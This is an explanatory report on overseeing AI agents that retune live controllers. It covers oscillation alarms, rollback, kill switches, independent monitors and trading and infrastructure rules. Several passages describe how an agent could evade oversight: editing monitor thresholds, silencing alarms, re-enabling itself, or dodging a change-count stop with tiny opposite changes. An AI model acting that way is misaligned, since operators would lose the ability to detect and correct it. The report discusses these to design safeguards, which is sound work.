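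$$\text{IAE}=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i}|e(t)|\,dt$$

The detector counts a half-swing as large if its sum exceeds $2a/\omega$, where $a$ is the smallest amplitude worth detecting, such as 1% of the measurement range, and $\omega$ is the frequency at which the loop would oscillate at its stability limit. About ten large half-swings within 50 of the loop's critical periods trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold for the sum catches smaller oscillations but produces more false alarms.

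In *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools*, Hägglund describes a test of an oscillation detector on a paper mill's pulp controller. The detector raised an alarm after about three minutes of data. The oscillation had gone unnoticed for a long time because operators often had only a low-resolution bar graph to look at.

The method suits persistent oscillations better than fast-growing ones. In the pacing example, a half-swing takes 4.7 intervals, so the ten half-swings needed to trigger the alarm take 47. By then the error has grown from 1% to about 34% of the target, well past the point where a simple alarm set at 10% would have triggered. Requiring only four half-swings would trigger the alarm after 19 intervals, at an error of about 4%, but four unrelated disturbances within 500 intervals could also trigger it.

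An oscillation that follows a change may have another cause. Hägglund found that the most common cause is friction in a valve, and that lowering the gain in that case only makes the oscillation slower. To find the source, an engineer can switch the controller to manual. If the oscillation continues, it comes from outside the loop. Adaptive controllers tend to respond to an outside oscillation as if the gain were too high, so some ABB controllers stop adapting as soon as they detect an oscillation. The same rule would stop an AI agent from making the problem worse with another change before anyone had diagnosed it.

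### The cost of false alarms

A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then mean about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% about 29. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) found in simulation that stricter settings cut the share of fault-free runs with a false alarm from 90% to 10%, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes.

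The first automatic response should cause little disruption. Freezing an agent unnecessarily three times a day would do little harm, but three unnecessary shutdowns a day could do more harm than the faults they were meant to prevent. A more disruptive response can require a higher threshold or a second signal.

Alarms also need hysteresis so that they don't switch rapidly on and off. In the simulated chemical plant of *OperAItor*, a high alarm starts at a threshold and clears only when the measurement has fallen a set distance below it. Acknowledging an alarm there does not change the plant or release an interlock, so an agent's acknowledgement is not evidence that it has fixed anything.

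### How long a person has to act

If a swing grows by a factor $r$ in each interval of length $\Delta t$, the time it takes to grow from an alarm level $A$ to a damaging level $D$ is

$$t=\Delta t\,\frac{\ln(D/A)}{\ln r}$$

With $r=1.078$, growth from 1% of the target to an alarm set at 10% takes about 31 intervals, and growth from 10% to 100% takes another 31. If reports arrive one interval later still, a case the table also covers, growth rises to about 13% per interval.

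| Length of interval | From 10% to 100% at 7.8% growth | From 10% to 100% at 13% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 1 minute | 31 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 1 hour | 31 hours | 19 hours |

In that time, a person has to notice the alarm, find the cause and make the correction, and the plant has to respond. Reversal must be automatic if those steps together could take longer than $t$.

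Real incidents suggest how long people need to reverse a bad change. On 12 June 2025, a policy change at Google Cloud activated faulty code and caused widespread errors. No AI agent was involved. The code had passed a region-by-region rollout because nothing had triggered the faulty part, according to Google's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had a switch ready to disable the faulty part after about 25, and finished applying it within 40. At 7.8% growth, a team that needed 40 minutes after the alarm would be fast enough only if each interval lasted at least 78 seconds. The AWS engineers who disabled failover needed 164 minutes after detection, which would be too slow even with five-minute intervals.

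An earlier alarm gains the most time in slow loops. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% gains about nine intervals, which is 46 minutes in a five-minute loop but only nine seconds in a one-second loop. The damaging level must be set at the last point from which the plant can recover. In the earlier runaway example, no correction works once the deviation exceeds 5, even if physical damage starts only at 10.

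### Why old settings may not restore the plant

Restoring a setting does not undo what the controller has stored. Suppose an agent raises the pacing gain $k$ from 0.04 to 0.08 before the dip in traffic described earlier, and the stored bid climbs to 42.8 cents against a maximum of 12 cents. If an engineer restores 0.04 when traffic recovers, the stored bid falls half as fast as it would at 0.08. It takes 39 intervals instead of 20 to get back below the maximum, and the overspend rises from $400 to $780. The engineer has to cap the stored bid as well.

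The plant may also have used up its reserves. If an agent has emptied a chilled-water tank overnight, restoring the old schedule won't supply the stored cooling needed for a hot afternoon. In an ad market, rivals may have raised their bids in response to the change, so the old bid buys fewer ads.

Some actions, such as a completed trade, cannot be reversed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying these actions before a change takes effect and applying stricter controls to them. It also treats rollback as a recovery procedure that needs testing, because restoring an old prompt may leave an agent's memory or tools in an incompatible state.

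### Overload that sustains itself

A metastable failure is a bad state that continues after its original cause is gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Client software repeats any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. If a surge leaves 140 requests in the queue, each new request waits four steps and the client sends it again. The server then receives about 60 requests per step, so the queue keeps growing even though customers are again making only 30.

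Returning to the normal load cannot end this failure because the load is already normal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that, in incident reports, only drastic measures such as a restart or cutting off communication have stopped such failures. Better-designed systems can prevent them by waiting longer before each repeated request or by serving original requests first.

Metastable failures can also oscillate. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a commercial gaming platform where some servers crashed and the rest became overloaded. The overloaded servers missed their regular status signals, so the software managing them put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep faster than the replacements woke, so too few were running and the replacements became overloaded too. The cycle continued after the crashed servers had recovered. The redesigned software delays sleep commands until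 the replacements have had time to start.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, which attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to such failures. These were failures of conventional software, but an agent could trigger one by shortening a timeout or removing servers that looked idle, and undoing the change might not end it.

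### Four steps of a safe reversal

1. **Freeze the agent.** Remove its permission to make changes and cancel any that are still waiting. Otherwise an old proposal could arrive late and overwrite the repair, as a delayed plan did at AWS.
2. **Hand over smoothly.** Start the fallback controller from the actuator's present position, so that the switch itself causes no jolt.
3. **Reset internal states.** Clear errors that accumulated while the actuator was at its limit, and discard stored values that the agent's settings produced.
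4. **Recover at a limited rate.** Move the plant back in steps small enough for it to absorb, and check the result of each one.

Suppose a heater is running at 1,200 watts when the fallback controller takes over, the room is two degrees too cold, and the fallback's proportional gain is 500 watts per degree. The proportional term supplies 1,000 watts, so the integral term has to start at 200 to keep the power steady. If it still held 1,500 watts from earlier use, the power would jump to 2,500. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, offers a PID controller with a tracking mode that adjusts the integral term so that the controller's output follows the active signal until it takes over. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) uses a form of PID that calculates changes in output instead of the output itself, so a new gain causes no jump.

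A smooth start also preserves a bad output at first, so the later steps are necessary. The rate of recovery should match what the slowest shared resource can handle. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) recounts that after Google fixed its June 2025 fault, programs restarting in some large regions overloaded the database they all depended on, which Google called a "herd effect". If a database can serve 100 restarting programs a minute, 2,000 programs need at least 20 minutes.

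The agent should then stay frozen for at least the plant's dwell time. *AURORA* (2025), a design in which AI agents diagnose and replace a controller, blocks any further switch until that time has passed.

### Stop, freeze or roll back

| Response | Suitable case | Case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch: stop all control action | An order router that has lost its count of filled shares | A server room that would use up its two-degree margin in four minutes without cooling |
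| Freeze: keep the controller running with its current settings | An agent that keeps switching between two stable settings | A gain that is already unstable, so the swings keep growing |
| Rollback: restore the last good settings | A bad new gain on a plant that has not changed | A plant that has changed, so the old gain is no longer stable |

An automatic rollback can reverse a good decision. Suppose reports begin to arrive two intervals late, and an agent correctly lowers $k$ from 0.08 to 0.05. The swings that built up before the change still trigger the alarm, so the rollback restores 0.08 and the swings grow again. Knight's engineers likewise spread their fault by restoring old software. It is safer to roll back to a setting that engineers have tested for the worst delay they expect. In this example, a gain of 0.03 stays stable with a delay of up to four intervals, though it corrects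 errors more slowly.

Kill switches need testing too. For about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025, the internet services company Cloudflare failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network. Engineers had used a kill switch on a type of rule they had never used it on before. According to Cloudflare (2025), the switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code failed because it needed a result from that rule. The error had gone undetected for years.

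### Separate monitors and fallbacks

A monitor that shares the agent's sensors or model will tend to make the same mistakes as the agent, as an AI reviewer would. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate components can have the same design faults, and favours using different algorithms or types of sensor.

The agent and the monitor also need separate permissions. The agent must not be able to edit the monitor's thresholds, silence its alarms or turn itself back on. The monitor must be able to block the agent's changes without relying on the agent. If they both depend on one cloud service, an outage could disable the agent and the means of replacing it at the same time, so the fallback should run locally.

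A monitor can run inside the plant's control system and still be independent if it has its own sensor and the agent cannot change its code. Hägglund recommends placing it there because external computers often lack the controller's settings and operating mode. Without that information, a monitor could mistake manual operation or saturation for a fault.

### Tests of automatic recovery

Few researchers have built rollback for AI agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory. Even fewer had a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as payments.

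*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested automatic rollback after upgrades to embodied agents, which act through a physical body such as a robot. When sensor noise, delays or other conditions changed after an upgrade, rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, but the agents' task performance recovered only partially. At that rate, a plant that needed one rollback a month would have two or three failed rollbacks a year, so it would need another way to stop the agent.

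Detection can work much better than recovery. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) studied reasoning agents, not plant controllers. A monitor detected instability in 79% of episodes, but the agent recovered in only 3% of those. Disabling rollback raised the recovery rate to 11%, though recovery took longer. The study attributes the low rate to evidence that stayed corrupted. Returning to an earlier state does not help an agent that then receives the same bad data.

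Fallback controllers have a stronger record on physical equipment, including the mobile-robot test in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. They can still perform badly if control passes back and forth. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) simulated a four-rotor drone whose planning controller handed over to a simpler one whenever it found no valid plan. Control switched between them about 29 times per run, and steps that involved the fallback accounted for 92% of the variation in the motor commands. One possible reason is that the planner had to start from the command the fallback had requested, even if the motors could not deliver it. If no achievable command was close enough to that request, the fallback acted again. Starting from the command the motors actually received would avoid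 this.

Plant operators can gather their own evidence by rehearsing reversals under safe conditions, but they would need many rehearsals. Thirty successes in a row would show, at 95% confidence, only that the procedure fails less than about 10% of the time under those conditions.

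## What do laws and official guidance require?

European law requires trading firms to test annually how they would shut down an algorithm. Regulators wrote the main trading rules before AI agents could retune an algorithm, so firms have to work out how duties meant for human staff apply to software. Outside trading, official documents on AI in control systems are mostly voluntary or cover only some uses.

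### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

The most detailed duties are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. It binds investment firms that trade by algorithm in the EU, and the UK kept a version of it after Brexit.

A firm must test an algorithm that executes orders in an environment separate from live trading before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's positions, the number of instruments it trades and venues it uses, and the price, value and number of its orders.

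A designated person must review every material change to the live trading systems before it takes effect, and larger changes need a deeper review. For software changes, the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. These records are designed for changes made by people, so if an AI agent retunes an algorithm, the firm needs to name someone responsible for the agent's changes.

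RTS 6 also requires automatic checks on each order before it reaches the market. These checks block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and limit how many messages the firm can send. Another control switches the system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and a designated member of staff must turn it back on. In the chiller trials, too, software could end AI control but only a person could restore it.

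The trader in charge and an independent risk-control function must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must follow within five seconds of an event. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in five seconds.

The best-known requirement in RTS 6 is a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades or stop a faulty algorithm from sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing its remaining positions without disrupting the market.

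### When small changes add up

In February 2026 the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published non-binding advice on these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. According to ESMA, the rules apply whenever a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. ESMA's examples include software that chooses between aggressive and passive ways of executing an order. An agent that only raised the urgency setting of a bank's execution algorithm would therefore probably fall under the rules, even though it never sent an order itself.

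Firms have to retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include new pricing logic, different alert triggers, a replacement data feed and a retrained machine-learning model. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

ESMA's definition, read literally, makes every new gain a material change, because changing a gain alters the controller's behaviour. Testing or reviewing every adjustment would be impractical, and ESMA sets no numerical threshold below which a change is exempt. A firm could test an approved range of gains as a whole and treat only changes outside that range as material. ESMA does not describe this approach, so the firm would have to justify it to its national regulator.

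The briefing also covers the fault that caused Knight's losses. When an algorithm splits a parent order into child orders, limits on each child order are not enough to stop it from looping and sending too many. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total of the child orders against the parent order.

ESMA distinguishes mandatory hard blocks from soft blocks, which are optional warnings at lower thresholds. A trader may override a soft block. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to a hard block's limit, and the trader may not split an order to get around it. An AI agent should face the same restriction.

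ESMA considers an investment firm fully responsible for an algorithm it buys from a vendor and says the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. A firm that uses an agent hosted by an AI company would need its own way to cut off the agent's access.

Detailed rules have not produced uniformly good controls. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' checks on orders. Most firms had built such checks into their trading, but practices often differed between firms and were not always robust.

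Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU law it supplements, mentions AI. ESMA wants national regulators to examine how firms take AI into account in the annual self-assessment that RTS 6 requires. It also says that algorithms should be explainable, since compliance staff must understand in general how they work. The law firm CMS notes in its commentary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, that many AI tools may not meet that standard. CMS adds that a separate EU regime, REMIT II, covers algorithmic trading in wholesale energy. Using an agent to trade electricity may therefore carry specific legal duties that using one to adjust a power plant's output does not.

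### The American market access rule

American law focuses on the point where orders leave the broker. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to establish, document and maintain controls that limit their financial exposure. These controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear erroneous. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control.

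This approach helps with overseeing AI agents because the limit works the same way whether a person or an agent changed the algorithm. But the rule does not require anyone to approve a new gain or setpoint. If a broker's capital threshold is $100 million, an unstable algorithm could lose a lot of money before reaching it.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of these controls and an annual certification that each firm's chief executive bases on the tests. It also refers to a separate rule requiring people to register if they design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. An AI agent can't register, so a firm that let one make significant modifications would presumably need a registered person to take responsibility for them.

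*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027. FINRA's annual oversight reports explain what it expects but do not create new legal duties.

### Guidance for industrial plants and grids

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australia's cybersecurity centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is guidance for critical infrastructure. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law.

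The agencies' guidance treats AI that gives advice differently from AI that acts. Operators can handle an AI system's recommendations through their existing management-of-change process. AI that directly influences control needs more caution, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The agencies urge operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decisions), both for safety and because an AI system can add delay.

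When AI updates the control logic itself, CISA and its partners want points at which a person can intervene. Safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state can trigger these points. An agent could still make routine adjustments alone. For example, a cooling agent could change setpoints within an approved range but wait for an operator when two thermometers give conflicting readings or a chiller shuts down. The guidance does not specify how far the readings should differ or how long the agent should wait.

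The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They say predictive machine learning is typically used in the layers that run a plant, and language models in its business systems. A language model that retunes a PID controller would go beyond that typical use.

Operators should first test the AI on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic non-production systems, including ones with real hardware connected, and only then on the live plant. CISA and its partners also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of AI performance. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines.

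To keep attackers out, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent access in. This works for an AI that only gives advice, but a supervisory agent that changes settings needs some route back to the controller. An operator could limit that route to one narrow channel that accepts only a few named settings and checks each value against its limits.

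In the United States, power companies must also follow NERC's reliability standards. These include cybersecurity standards that require grid operators to authorise and document software changes on important control systems. The cybersecurity standards cover the software and its security, so this requirement might not apply to an agent that only changed a setpoint.

More general guidance followed on 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026) and agencies from five countries released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In a passage quoted by the technology company TinyFish, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For a live controller, that would favour a tested fallback and a narrow range of settings over small additional energy savings.

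### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into four classes. ESMA summarises these as prohibited systems, high-risk systems with strict obligations, limited-risk systems with transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems with no specific rules. Algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, which the EU reviews every year. According to CMS, the high-risk uses in finance include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An agent that adjusted life insurance premiums could therefore face stricter duties under the Act than one that retuned a bank's trading algorithm.

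The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The preamble's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

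An ordinary energy optimiser is probably not a safety component. If an agent sets water temperatures to save electricity in a data centre, and separate interlocks protect the equipment, its purpose is efficiency. It could arguably still count under the broader definition, because a bad setting could overheat servers, which are property. The case for counting it is stronger if the agent can change the temperature alarms or if no independent system would catch its mistakes. An agent meant to prevent dangerous voltages on a power grid would be a much clearer example of a safety component.

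The Act also classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, and EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against automation bias, and override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. In a server room, that would mean switching to a fallback controller, not stopping all cooling. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require them to approve each action in advance.

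High-risk systems must also keep logs automatically, and organisations using them must generally retain those logs for at least six months. Before putting an infrastructure system into use, its provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act, but does not need an outside assessor. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles approving an envelope, because a provider could describe in advance how a cooling agent retrains each day and which tests a new model must pass, and would need a new assessment only for changes outside that plan.

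Under the Act as adopted, the duties on listed high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and the duties on AI in regulated products to August 2028 at the latest. Operators planning a deployment need to check the Act's current text for the date that applies.

### American guidance on incidents

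In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act without authority. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

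The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators and unauthorised financial transactions. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions do not count as uninstructed.

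Many failures of a supervisory agent would probably fall outside this definition. For example, an agent might be allowed to set a gain anywhere between 0.04 and 0.06 and choose 0.06, which makes the loop unstable because reports have begun to arrive late. The agent has stayed within its authority, so its bad decision is not a control incident, whereas silencing the alarm without permission would be. An operator that investigated only control incidents could miss the more ordinary failure, even if both did the same damage.

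Earlier NIST slides, presented in May 2026, had a broader scope and included operational failures in settings such as critical infrastructure among their examples of AI malfunctions.

Several of the October practices would still suit a live controller. NIST, NSA and CISA advise giving agents only the access they need, stating the limits of each task, and building mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent. They also recommend scoring the severity of incidents, holding drills, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The practices also include reporting near misses, from which an operator could learn how often a safety filter or fallback had prevented harm.

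### The requirements by sector

The table compares the provisions above. These documents impose no such duty for advertising, retail pricing or ordinary buildings, but other laws may apply.

| Area | Prior testing | Approval of changes | Stop mechanism | Logging | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, EU | In a separate environment, and again after a substantial change | A designated person reviews material changes | Cancel unexecuted orders; shut down the algorithm | What changed, when, who made the change and who approved it | Binding |
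| Trading, US | Periodic tests of the broker's risk controls | Not required for each change to an algorithm | Automatic rejection of orders beyond preset limits | Records of the controls and procedures | Binding |
| Critical infrastructure, joint guidance | Test equipment, then realistic systems, then the live plant | Existing change process for advice; points for human intervention in active control | Return to conventional or manual control | AI inputs and outputs under a separate identity | Voluntary |
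| Critical infrastructure, high-risk systems in the EU | Provider's assessment before use | New assessment after a substantial modification | Stop button or similar procedure leading to a safe state | Automatic, generally kept for at least six months | Binding once the duties apply |
| Highly capable agents, US incident guidance | Tests of the controls on the agent | No procedure for routine changes to settings | Rapid blocking or termination | Evidence collected and retained after an incident | Voluntary |
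| Advertising and retail pricing | Firm decides | Firm decides | Firm decides | Firm decides | No specific duty in these documents |
| Ordinary buildings | Joint guidance is useful but aimed at critical infrastructure | Owner decides | Owner decides | Owner decides | No specific duty in these documents |

The strictest rules do not always cover the agents with the most power over a physical process. EU law requires prior testing and a named approver for an agent that times a small share order, but an agent that sets the temperature of a large office building may need neither.

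### What firms have to decide for themselves

Advertising platforms and retailers must obey consumer, contract and competition law. These laws deal mostly with results, such as a misleading price, an improper charge or coordination with a rival. They generally let the firm decide how high a controller's gain may go, how long an agent must wait between changes, and who can restore the old settings. Building owners must likewise meet fire and equipment safety rules, but those rules seldom determine how to tune an energy-saving controller.

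Firms can borrow from the trading rules where the risks are similar. An ad platform could check the combined spending of a campaign's bids against the campaign's budget, as ESMA expects for child orders. It could also switch an agent off after a set number of consecutive changes in the same direction, and keep it off until a person turns it back on. The agent could avoid that stop by occasionally making a tiny change in the other direction, so the platform would still need a limit on cumulative change.

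The time limits need adjusting for each loop. An alert within five seconds is useful for a trading system, but for an ad controller that updates every 15 minutes, the alert only has to arrive before the next update.

A building owner who buys an AI product must rely on the contract for much of their protection. CISA and its partners suggest terms that let the operator decide when to disable AI features and require the vendor to report signs that its AI can take inappropriate action. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. The owner could also require the vendor to announce each new model version before installing it, to leave time for a review.
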